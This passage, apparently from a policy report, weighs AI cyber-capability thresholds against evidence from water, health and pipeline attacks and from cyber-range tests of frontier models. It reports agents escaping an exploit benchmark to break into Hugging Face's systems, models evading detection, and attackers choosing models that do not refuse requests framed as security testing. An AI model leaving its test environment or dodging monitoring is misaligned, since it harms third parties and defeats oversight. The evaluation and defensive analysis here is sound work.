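Attackers could already reach weak targets before AI, so it is hard to tell how many of their victims they would have missed without it. Ordinary software has long been able to find exposed firewalls and try common passwords on them. AWS read the attacker's files and believes that the FortiGate campaign would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team, but it could not compare the campaign with what the same attacker would have achieved using conventional tools. We can't tell from the time-to-exploit figures either, because Mandiant's average had already fallen below zero in 2024, before the agent campaigns described here.

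AIAIAI.FYI's *CISA warns attackers use AI agent frameworks like ARTEX and PentAGI* (2026) reports CISA's view that these tools speed up and widen intrusions without changing attackers' methods, and that basic defences still apply. This view counts against the idea that AI has made attackers more ingenious, but it is compatible with a volume threshold, which concerns the speed and breadth of attacks.

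A harder problem is that attackers can switch models. The PaperCut agents used a DeepSeek model, and the FBI found that Chinese models are the most common choice in ARTEX because they are capable, relatively cheap and don't visibly refuse requests presented as security testing. If a criminal can replace one developer's model with a freely available one and break into almost as many organisations, safeguards on the first model prevent little harm.

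Amazon's threshold deals with this by counting only uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools. For a volume threshold, that baseline could let the danger grow unnoticed. Suppose each new model lets an attacker break into 20% more organisations than the best one already available. After ten models, the attacker could break into about six times as many organisations (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), though no single model would have added much. A developer could track this growth by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the conventional tools of 2024. The comparison with available models would still be useful for judging what withholding a model could achieve.

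### Evidence that could decide it

An experiment could separate AI's contribution from that of conventional tools. Evaluators would build several hundred simulated organisations, with weak and strong defences in roughly the proportions found on the internet, and give operators of similar skill a week to attack them. Some operators would have only conventional tools, some the best freely available model and some the new model. If operators with conventional tools broke into 90 organisations and those with the new model into 100, a volume threshold would have little to measure, but if the figures were 10 and 100, the case for one would be strong. The simulated organisations would need defenders who also use AI because, as Sperisen and colleagues note, tests of attack alone leave out AI's help to defenders.

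Comparing real campaigns would be easier. Criminals had used earlier PaperCut flaws for extortion, so investigators could compare those campaigns with the one in 2026 by the time from advisory to hundredth victim, the size of the team, and the share of victims whose whole network the attackers took over. They would have to allow for differences between the flaws and find out how many targets each attacker tried. Reuters could report that number for the e-commerce campaign because the attacker had left the platform exposed, but AWS doesn't give it for the firewalls.

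The dispute over whether to sum harm across victims depends on how much each victim loses. Insurers and incident response firms could record the losses of a sample of the 395 PaperCut organisations over a year. If most of them only had to rebuild a print server and reset some passwords, hundreds of compromises would add up to little harm. If a handful suffered most of the damage, the number of victims would be a poor guide to harm, and a threshold should count deep compromises instead. Large losses across most of the sample would be the best evidence for counting every victim.

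## Critical services with weak defences

A count of victims also leaves out the people who depend on each victim. Losing a print server inconveniences a school'sיown staff and pupils, but a water plant shutdown can affect a whole town, including its hospital. Yet the plant may be no better defended than the school.

US law defines critical infrastructure by the consequences of losing it. The definition dates from 2001, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Use of Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act Funds* (2026). It covers systems "so vital to the United States" that losing them would debilitate security, the economy or public health. The definition doesn't consider how well a system is defended, so critical and non-critical systems alike can be hard or soft targets.

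| | Weakly defended | Well defended |
|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | Water plants with controllers open to the internet in July 2026 | US nuclear power stations, whose operators must by law protect safety and control systems from cyber attack |
| **Not critical** | Unpatched school print servers in the PaperCut campaign | An ordinary person's up-to-date iPhone |

### Water

The EPA leads federal efforts to protect nearly 170,000 US water and wastewater systems. In October 2024, its Office of Inspector General scanned the public-facing networks of 1,062 drinking water systems, each serving at least 50,000 people. The office's *Management Implication Report* (2024) lists critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 systems, which serve about 26.6 million people. Another 211 systems, serving 82.7 million, had less serious weaknesses.

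The scan examined these networks from outside without trying to break in, and its scores also covered things like email security. A bad score therefore doesn't prove that an attacker could have reached the pumps, and a good score is only weak evidence of security, because such a scan can't show what an intruder would find behind a login page. The scan also left out every small system.

In 2024, EPA announced that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected did not fully comply with the Safe Drinking Water Act's requirements for risk assessments and emergency plans. The 70% figure therefore mainly measures missing or inadequate planning. Only some of the systems had weaknesses that an intruder would look for, such as default passwords, one login shared by all staff, or accounts that former employees could still use.

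EPA's newest figures describe its own work more than the state of the sector. EPA (2026) reports that in 2025 it found weaknesses at 277 water systems, some of them in the technology that controls treatment, and eliminated 350 vulnerabilities. In the 2025 fiscal year, its inspectors assessed cybersecurity risk in 179 drinking water inspections. The United States has about 153,000 drinking water systems, or roughly 850 for each of those inspections.

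Attacks in July 2026 showed how weakly some of these systems were defended. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes attacks on the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. The attackers reached these controllers directly over the internet, then changed the devices' passwords and network addresses so that staff could no longer monitor or operate the equipment. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, some with flooding or a loss of water pressure. By 6 August the attackers had targeted systems in at least a dozen states, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*.

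The missing controls were basic. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the attackers targeted devices with no additional protection from the internet, including some that still had the manufacturer's username and password. Over 30 of the targeted systems were in Minnesota. In the town of Braham, the treatment plant's pump stopped, threatening the water supply to about 1,700 people. Officials suspected Iran, but an amateur could easily have used the same method, with or without AI.

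WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) summarizes a CISA warning that the attackers had targeted utilities of all sizes, including some with mature security programmes. Even a utility that watches its office network closely may have a controller at a remote pumping station with its own mobile connection. An attacker who wants to stop that pump only has to get past the controller's security.

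### Health and fuel

Change Healthcare, part of the insurer UnitedHealth, handled about 15 billion transactions a year between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. In February 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a remote-access portal that did not require multi-factor authentication, as UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that May. Nine days later, they encrypted the company's systems. Many pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and hospitals waited weeks for payment. In an American Hospital Association survey that March, 74% of responding hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but the criminals had also taken data on about 190 million people.

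Ireland's public health service lacked a security team able to act on warnings. According to a review the service commissioned from the consultancy PwC, an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet in March 2021. Antivirus software on that computer detected the intruder's tools within two weeks, but it was set only to report them, not block them. The intruder spent eight weeks in the network before encrypting it in May. Hospitals across the country lost their computer systems and cancelled appointments, and the service took until September to restore all its servers.

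The Colonial Pipeline case, also from May 2021, resembles the Change Healthcare case. The pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the Senate that criminals had got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. They encrypted business computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. It stayed shut for five days, and thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

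A second login factor stops nearly all attempts to use a leaked password, and might have kept the criminals out of both Change Healthcare and Colonial. Neither break-in required a zero-day or even a known software flaw.

### How far manual operation limits the harm

Such intrusions may do little physical harm if staff can run the equipment by hand. In Braham, workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours, while residents used water stored in a tank. Officials found no evidence that the July attacks had compromised the safety of drinking water, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), the Government Accountability Office's testimony to Congress, reports that earlier ransomware attacks on water systems in California,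 New Jersey and Nevada also led to temporary manual operation.

But manual operation did not prevent the flooding or the loss of pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The FBI and EPA found that the damage at each utility depended partly on its ability to switch to manual control. Some utilities had to run manually for a sustained period, which is difficult with few staff. Cavendish, Vermont, has two operators for its water and wastewater combined, according to McLaughlin.

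Staff also have to notice that something is wrong. In Braham, they could tell the pump had stopped. Shortly before the attacks, CISA warned in an advisory that Iranian hackers had altered the logic in controllers so that equipment could become unsafe without alerting anyone (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At least one organisation found unexplained changes to its controllers' programs in July. If an attacker changes a chemical dose while the screens look normal, staff have no reason to take over until a water test or separate alarm reveals the problem.

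Working manually helped less in health and fuel. Change Healthcare's 15 billion transactions a year come to about 41 million a day, far too many to process on paper. Irish hospitals kept treating patients with pen and paper but had to postpone a lot of care. Colonial ran one section of its pipeline manually for a time, but this did not prevent shortages. After a 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratories for several London hospitals, King's College Hospital found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

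Manual fallback therefore protects equipment better than it protects continuous service. An evaluator who counts it toward a target's hardness has to specify whether the attacker aims to break the pump or to cut off the water supply for a week.

The cases support the sceptics on the scale of the harm. None of these attacks came near the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. UnitedHealth put its own 2024 costs from the Change Healthcare attack at about $3 billion. The EPA Office of Inspector General cites an estimate that a one-day disruption of water service across the whole country could jeopardize $43.5 billion of economic activity. If the loss is proportional to the number of people affected, simultaneous outages at all 97 water systems with serious weaknesses would put about $3.4 billion a day at risk and would have to last about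 a month to reach $100 billion. Attacks on small plants that staff can restart within hours are very unlikely to cause losses on that scale. A provider like Change Healthcare is more worrying, because an attack through one weak login there disrupted hospitals across the country.

### Why the gap persists

Many small operators have nobody to do security work. Hinchman lists staff shortages, old equipment and tight budgets among the reasons that water systems remain vulnerable, and notes that the legal duty to provide clean, safe water can take priority over security. Patching an office computer may take minutes, but a fix for a water controller needs the manufacturer's certification and may require the plant to stop. Some old controllers have no fix. One Minnesota wastewater operator told McLaughlin that he had kept such technology out of his system because securing it would take too much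 time, money and expertise.

Federal money hasn't clearly strengthened these defences. Congress provided $3.8 billion in extra drinking water grants for 2022 and 2023, and the EPA urged states to use the increase to make water systems more resilient. The EPA Office of Inspector General could not determine how much went to physical or cyber security, because states did not have to report it, and concluded that states may not have prioritized security. The Department of Homeland Security's 2027 budget request for infrastructure assessments and related security work is only about 58% of the 2026 budget for that work.

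UnitedHealth had revenue of over $370 billion in 2023, so a lack of money can't explain the Change Healthcare case. Witty said company policy required a second login factor on such systems, but that Change, which UnitedHealth had bought in 2022, still had older technology. Colonial's old account was not supposed to be in use. In both cases, a large company had left an old route into its network without the protection it used elsewhere.

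Even a company that knows about a weakness may have too little reason to fix it, because others bear much of the loss. Suppose a day's outage would cost a utility $50,000 and the businesses in its town $2 million. If the utility expects one such outage in the next ten years, spending $200,000 to prevent it would make sense for the town but lose the utility money. Hospitals that waited for payments after the Change Healthcare attack and drivers who couldn't buy petrol after the Colonial Pipeline attack had no say in how those companies protected their logins.

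Regulation could correct this, but the rules for water exempt many of the weakest operators. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires risk assessments and emergency plans only from community systems that serve more than 3,300 people, about twice the population of Braham. Hinchman reports that the EPA has identified the lack of a cyber risk assessment requirement for small drinking water systems and for wastewater systems as a critical gap, and that the agency says it has limited legal power to close it. Among the systems the law does cover, 19%, serving 40 million people, had not certified their assessments and plans in 2022, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Met 2018 Water Security Requirements but Needs to Improve Oversight* (2022).

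Attempts to tighten water cybersecurity rules have met strong opposition. The EPA withdrew a 2023 cybersecurity order after Republican-led states and industry groups sued, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ) news digest *Hacks on U.S. Water Supply Follow Years of Warnings and Neglect* (2026). Willson (2026) reports in *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* that two Senate Democrats introduced a bill in August 2026 to set standards. By contrast, the US government imposed mandatory security requirements on major pipelines within months of the Colonial attack.

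Most of the other help for water systems is voluntary, including CISA's baseline of security measures. The December 2025 revision, *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals Version 2.0* (2025), acknowledges a gap in adoption between smaller organisations and larger utilities and agencies. It says the smaller ones often struggle to turn high-level goals into concrete action.

CISA chose goals that it considers affordable for small organisations, but its cost ratings don't suit those organisations well. A "low" cost is under 5% of an organisation's annual security budget, which is less than $250 for a town that spends $5,000 a year on security and meaningless for a town with no such budget. CISA also cautions that its ratings for cost, impact and ease apply mainly to office systems and not necessarily to industrial ones. In the previous version of the goals, CISA asked for a policy of changing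 default passwords on new industrial devices but not on existing ones, because changing them on existing devices would take significantly more work. Controllers with unchanged default passwords were among the targets in July 2026.

*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) calls for hands-on help for small utilities and stronger defences for large ones. A new group has begun connecting rural utilities with resources (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). It plans to work through the contractors that already provide security to the sector, which would spare each town from hiring its own expert. But one contractor's mistake can expose many towns at once. The FBI and EPA warn that similar network set-ups from outside suppliers may have let the July attackers repeat their successes. CISA's revised goals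 include a new one on managing this kind of risk.

### Two ways for a threshold to go wrong

OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to zero-day exploits against "hardened real-world critical systems". That wording covers nuclear power stations but not Braham's water plant, Change Healthcare's portal or Colonial's old account. A model that could find every exposed water controller in the country and lock out their operators in one night would not qualify under this description, or under the other route to Critical, which also requires hardened targets.

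Such a model might still meet OpenAI's lower threshold, High. One way to meet it requires "reasonably hardened" targets, which these are not. The other requires automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, so whether the model qualifies depends on whether an unchanged password counts as a vulnerability. OpenAI could also decide that the model removes a bottleneck to scaling attacks, which is the broader concern behind High. But safeguards for a model that can cut off water in hundreds of towns shouldn't depend on a generous reading of the threshold.

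Thresholds that mention critical infrastructure but not its defences have the opposite fault, because they are too easy to meet. One of Magic's conditions, for example, concerns a talented undergraduate attacking critical infrastructure. If the target were a controller with a default password, the student would not need the model or the $1 million of computing that Magic allows. Almost any model would meet the condition if it were read literally, and a developer that wanted to avoid this would have to decide privately which infrastructure counts.

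Microsoft's High threshold partly avoids the problem by requiring "meaningful uplift", since a model adds little for an attacker who could already log in with a default password. But the result depends on which utility the evaluator considers. The same model might help a novice a great deal against a utility with patched systems and two-factor login, but hardly at all against an exposed controller or a nuclear power station, though all three are critical infrastructure.

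Meta's wording requires only the security typical of a type of environment, so it includes weakly defended utilities. But the standard falls wherever a whole sector neglects security. If most small water plants had exposed controllers, breaking into one would count as beating typical defences but would be little evidence of the model's skill. To interpret the result, a reader would need to know how many people depended on the plant and what defences separated its controllers from the internet.

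## Tests of AI models against defended networks and hardened software

Testers who build a simulated network, known as a cyber range, choose every defence in it, whereas few outsiders know what defences a real water plant has. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several ranges, and during 2026 it moved from a small network with weak defences to one designed to keep intruders out. AI developers and outside testing firms have also tested models on real browsers, operating systems and databases, which are hard to attack for different reasons.

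### The Last Ones

In The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate network, the attacker starts with access to the network and must take control of all of it. AISI estimates that this would take people about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed an industrial range called Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

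Each version had only ten attempts, so the rise from three completed attacks to six could be chance. Even if the rise was real, a small gain in reliability at each step could explain it, because small gains compound over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and one failure ended the attempt, a model would finish 3 of 10 attempts by passing each step 96.3% of the time, and 6 of 10 by passing each step 98.4% of the time.

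AISI built ranges because its earlier tests had become too easy. In those tests, a model exploits a weakness in a single system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level tests before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods, criticises tests of this kind as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defensive monitoring. The Last Ones is more realistic and more complex, but it has no defensive monitoring.

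AISI acknowledged this when it published the results. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalised for actions that would trigger an alert, so the chance of being noticed at each step in the earlier detection formula is zero. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

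### Zero Energy

AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network as threat-modelled, meaning the designers worked out in advance how someone might attack it. Experts then reviewed the design, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency.

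*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the defences. AISI and the American security company SpecterOps divided the network into three parts, for corporate systems, management and research, each with its own system of accounts and permissions. Administrators had to do their most sensitive work from a dedicated computer. The network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and software on the machines looked for malicious activity and could block it automatically.

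The builders also planted no route for the models to find, unlike in AISI's earlier ranges. In those ranges, a model that failed had missed a route known to exist. Here, the network might be impossible to break into, so a failure is hard to interpret until some attacker succeeds.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. The models started with a connection to the network but no login for it. AISI told them to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network and gave them no further guidance.

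GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run, also by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra typically beat this network with fewer tokens than the 100 million AISI had allowed models such as Mythos Preview for each attempt at The Last Ones, a much easier network.

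According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. This behaviour matters for hardness because a design review mainly protects against attacks the reviewers can think of.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably beat this network. At 95% confidence, its true success rate is above about 78%. But all 12 runs were against the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would beat other networks of similar quality. Testing it on a second network, designed by different builders, would add more information than another dozen runs on this one.

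### How hard Zero Energy was

Zero Energy was easier than its builders intended because they misconfigured the router, which let the models reach the protected internal services without first breaking into the network's outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI therefore treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as if the attacker already had a foothold. In the next version, AISI will test an attacker who starts outside the network separately from one who starts inside it.

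The error weakens any claim that the models could have broken in from the internet. It matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, where the attacker also starts inside. The finished network had a route that nobody had meant to leave open, even though specialists spent five months on it and the NCSC helped to review its architecture. Real companies make the same kind of mistake, often with less expert help.

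Two of the network's settings fell short of good practice. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they did not work well in the simulation. Credential Guard protects stored login secrets, and the models proved their success by obtaining one, though it doesn't cover every place where Windows stores them. The systems also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, the systems were at least ten weeks behind on patches, longer than the median patching time in Verizon's data on flaws already under attack. If the models relied on a flaw that vendors had since fixed, a fully patched network would have blocked that route.

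Zero Energy also differs from a real company in ways that could make it easier or harder to attack. It is small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. An intruder therefore has less to search through, but also fewer careless employees and neglected machines to exploit. Most organisations now depend on cloud services for logins, so a network entirely on its own premises is unusual. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using models to look for errors in the settings of AISI's own research platform, so testing on live cloud systems is feasible.

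AISI tested the models without the safeguards against cyber misuse that OpenAI applies to public versions. This is the right way to judge a capability threshold, because the threshold is used to decide which safeguards a model needs, but it is a misleading guide to what an ordinary criminal could do. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and separate monitoring can catch some of the rest. The Zero Energy results better indicate what someone could do after stealing the model, defeating its safeguards or gaining misuse of the less restricted version that OpenAI gives to approved security staff.

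The median cost of $168 is well within the budget of even OC1, RAND's weakest category of attacker. But AISI did not measure how much the models would help a person, and it can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Thesis9 points out that people spent five months building the network, so the news coverage that compared those months with the model's five hours doesn't show how long a human team would take to break in. Without that figure, Zero Energy can't be placed on a scale of hardness that starts from what attackers can do without AI.

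AISI calls the results "a floor" for the models' abilities, because the models might do better with improved tools, larger budgets or a human guide. AISI likewise thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says the result should lead all organisations to reconsider their risks. Its main advice, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), is to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. Both are sensible, but the case for exposing less rests mostly on older evidence, such as the studies that Woods and Seymour reviewed. Zero Energy hardly tested the outer defences because of the router error.

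### How OpenAI reached its Critical rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, three months before AISI published its results. The examples OpenAI published with its decision all concern software, so they are mainly relevant to the zero-day route to Critical rather than the novel-attack route.

ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. This is a weak test of hardness because vendors can patch known flaws, and a fully patched target would be safe from every exploit in the test. A model with a perfect score is still dangerous to anyone who hasn't installed the patches, such as the PaperCut victims. The model might also have seen discussions of the flaws, or the exploits themselves, in its training data.

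OpenAI shared the second worry, so it built a newer set from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set while using far fewer tokens. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the new model's score as 39.0%, equivalent to about eight of the 20 flaws, and adds that it scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder benchmark.

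The drop from 100% to 39% has at least two possible causes. The model may have remembered something about the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder to exploit because V8's developers keep adding protections. OpenAI's two scores aren't enough to tell which. If memory explains most of the gap, the 39% better predicts how the model would handle flaws disclosed after its release, but if the newer flaws are harder, the model has improved faster than that score suggests.

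The more important result on the newer set was that the model, while working on the known flaws, accidentally discovered two unknown ones and used them in an exploit. That is much closer to the wording of the Critical threshold, since a patched browser would still have been vulnerable to them.

OpenAI's strongest published evidence came from expert-led tests. In a hardened browser, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's rights into complete control of the machine. Exploit prices suggest that such products are among the most expensive to break.

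These tests left out the defender, but that matters less for software than for a network. An attacker can work on a private copy of a browser for as long as necessary, and the browser's maker will not see the failed attempts. The defender matters only later, when the attacker uses the exploit against an organisation that might notice it.

The tests are less convincing on breadth and on the model's independence. The threshold covers "many" critical systems, but OpenAI described expert tests on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also didn't say in its announcement how much the experts guided the model, although the threshold requires exploits "without human intervention". OpenAI could reasonably answer that almost every critical system includes browsers and operating systems, and that waiting to test more systems before tightening its controls would have been reckless.

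Zero Energy later provided evidence for the other route to Critical. AISI says its results support OpenAI's rating because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. OpenAI has since also rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, one level lower, failed every attempt on the same network.

Other developers have published nothing that allows a direct comparison. Anthropic's current policy, for example, has no cyber threshold. AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, though it expects to test other developers' models.

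### Irregular's tests of the same model

The testing company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on three sets of tasks. The largest, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
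| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (attacks with many stages) | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

These results fill part of the gap in OpenAI's evidence. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days in widely used products, including one that let it run commands on servers running a popular open-source database. This shows that the model's ability to break software extends beyond one browser and one operating system, to the kind of software that holds hospital, bank and government records. The model also broke the part of a common browser that runs web code, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox around it, and a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape that sandbox.

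The FrontierCyber results also show how difficult it is to rate a target's hardness in advance. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, yet GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones. Only the Elite challenges were clearly harder for the models than the rest. A threshold based on the other three labels would have used categories that hardly predicted what a model could break.

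Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", while OpenAI and AISI both say that it can beat hardened ones. All three can be right, because they tested different things and nobody has defined "hardened" or "fully hardened". Zero Energy was patched up to the summer, segmented and protected by automated tools, which is more protection than many companies manage. But it was not actively defended, because nobody could detect and remove an intruder. A reader could easily assume from the word "hardened" alone that it had human defenders.

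### Tests with a live defender

GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on almost everything Irregular measured, but both models evaded detection about half the time. If this holds more widely, tests without defenders exaggerate how much more dangerous the newer model is to a closely watched organisation, because they measure the skills that improved but not evasion. The evidence is thin. Irregular used only 22 single tasks across all three types, and models may be capable of more stealth than they show in tests that rarely reward it.

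For many organisations, leaving defenders out of a test may not change the result much. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than a day, while intruders in Mandiant's cases typically went unnoticed for two weeks. Even GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours would fit between a Friday evening and a Monday morning. A model that runs many failed experiments might set off far more alerts than a careful human intruder, but the alerts wouldn't stop it if nobody read them until Monday.

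An exercise with human attackers shows how much the defender's response matters. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that a team of CISA staff broke into both a water facility and a government body. The water facility quickly detected and isolated the intrusion, while the government body failed to act on its security alerts. A test that ended when the attackers first got in would have given both organisations the same result.

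Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes a test in which AI attackers faced an automated defender that changed the network's rules and closed off connections during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up, and in several military-style networks the defender stopped every attack. The company promotes its own software for this kind of defence, so it had a reason to choose favourable conditions. Even so, the results suggest that recording a defender only as present or absent is not enough, since this one stopped every attack in some networks and failed more than half the time in another.

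A cheaper method is to record what a defender would have seen. In its Cyber Weapon Index, Booz Allen scores models from network traffic, computer logs and the output of an intrusion detection system, rather than from the model's own account. Such records would let testers count the alerts an attack sets off, or end a run after a certain number. But testers would have to tell the model that alerts count against it. A model with no reason to avoid detection may use noisy methods simply because they are faster, so counting the alerts from past runs could make it look less capable of stealth than it is.

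AISI has said that it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to incidents. Human defenders would be expensive, because a team would have to watch every run around the clock, and the 23 successful runs on Zero Energy alone lasted about 650 hours in total, estimated from median run times. The team would also learn the model's habits, so the last run would be harder for the model than the first. An automated defender would be cheaper and could behave the same way every time, but the results would depend on how good it was, and testers would need to report its settings as carefully as the model's.

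Realistic tests also carry risks. In 2026, OpenAI's agents working on ExploitGym went outside the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later recreated the situation with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet, which prevents this kind of escape but also denies the model outside tools and information that a real attacker would have.

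Even a range with a well-staffed security team would probably make detection too easy. At a real company, the security team has to distinguish an intruder from thousands of employees who mistype passwords, install odd software and log in from airports. Zero Energy has no employees, so almost any unusual activity comes from the attacker. To find out whether a model can avoid detection, testers will have to simulate ordinary employees as well as defenders.

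## Isolated industrial control systems

An intruder who controls every computer in a company's offices may still have no way to damage the machines in its factory. Industrial sites usually keep office computers separate from factory machines, and some machines have protections that no software can override. But some isolated plants have little protection besides their isolation.

### Layers and air gaps

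Engineers often describe an industrial site using the Purdue model, which arranges its networks and equipment in layers. Roughly, from top to bottom:

- The office network handles email, orders and billing.
- A buffer zone holds servers that pass data between the office and the plant, so that the two never connect directly.
- The supervisory network has the screens from which operators run the plant and the workstations from which engineers reprogram it.
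- Controllers are small computers that read sensors and send commands to the equipment.
- The physical equipment includes pumps, valves, turbines and circuit breakers.

At a waterworks, for example, a sensor measures the level in a tank, and a controller opens a valve when the level drops below a minimum. An operator sets that minimum on a screen in the control room, and the office receives a daily total. An intruder who starts in the office normally has to work down through every layer to reach the valve.

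A strictly air-gapped plant has no wired or wireless connection to any other network, so staff carry data in and out by hand. People also use the term loosely for a plant that sits behind a firewall, uses a private mobile network or goes online only when a supplier needs to repair something. All of these leave a path that an attacker might find. Some plants instead use a one-way link, which lets readings out but physically cannot carry commands in. The link does not protect against an infected laptop that a technician connects inside the plant.

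*Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) describes the erosion of isolation, which was for decades a primary way of protecting industrial systems. Water Online's *ICS Cybersecurity 101* gives the example of pumps and controllers that once worked alone and now exchange data with cloud dashboards, tablets and suppliers' service portals. A site can lose its air gap as convenient connections like these are added, without anyone deciding to remove it.

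### Barriers to physical damage

Without a network path, an attacker needs a person or an object to carry the attack inside, such as a disloyal employee, a contractor's laptop or a removable drive. AI could help the attacker break into the contractor's office or write a convincing message to the employee, but somebody still has to enter the building. A strict air gap also stops the attacker from seeing results. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, OpenAI's models succeeded partly by running experiments and repairing their tools. Software that crosses an air gap has to work without such corrections, and the computers inside a plant probably can't run a capable model.

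The attacker must also understand the industrial process. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder at an Israeli food producer who forced open valves in the refrigeration system, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. Sending the commands was easy, but knowing which valve positions would wreck a compressor was hard. By contrast, ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of a coding error, and its code for changing the chlorine and pressure was barely written.

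AI could plausibly help a lot with general engineering knowledge, because much of it is in textbooks and manuals. It can't supply facts that exist only at the site, such as which valve a controller's seventh output is wired to or which limits the staff changed last winter. Attackers sometimes steal such information from the office network, and a model could then read thousands of drawings and logs much faster than a person.

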